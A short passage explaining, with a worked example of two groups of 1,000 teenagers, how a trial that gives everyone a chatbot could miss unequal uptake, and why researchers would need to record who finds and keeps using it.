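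Even a trial of that size could miss the kind of inequality in Amanda's figures, because researchers would recruit equal numbers from each group and give everyone the chatbot. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 teenagers, and a chatbot helps 20% of its users in each. If 200 teenagers in one group find it and only 50 in the other do, it would help 40 in the first group and 10 in the second. To detect this, researchers would also have to record who finds the chatbot and keeps using it once it is available to everyone.
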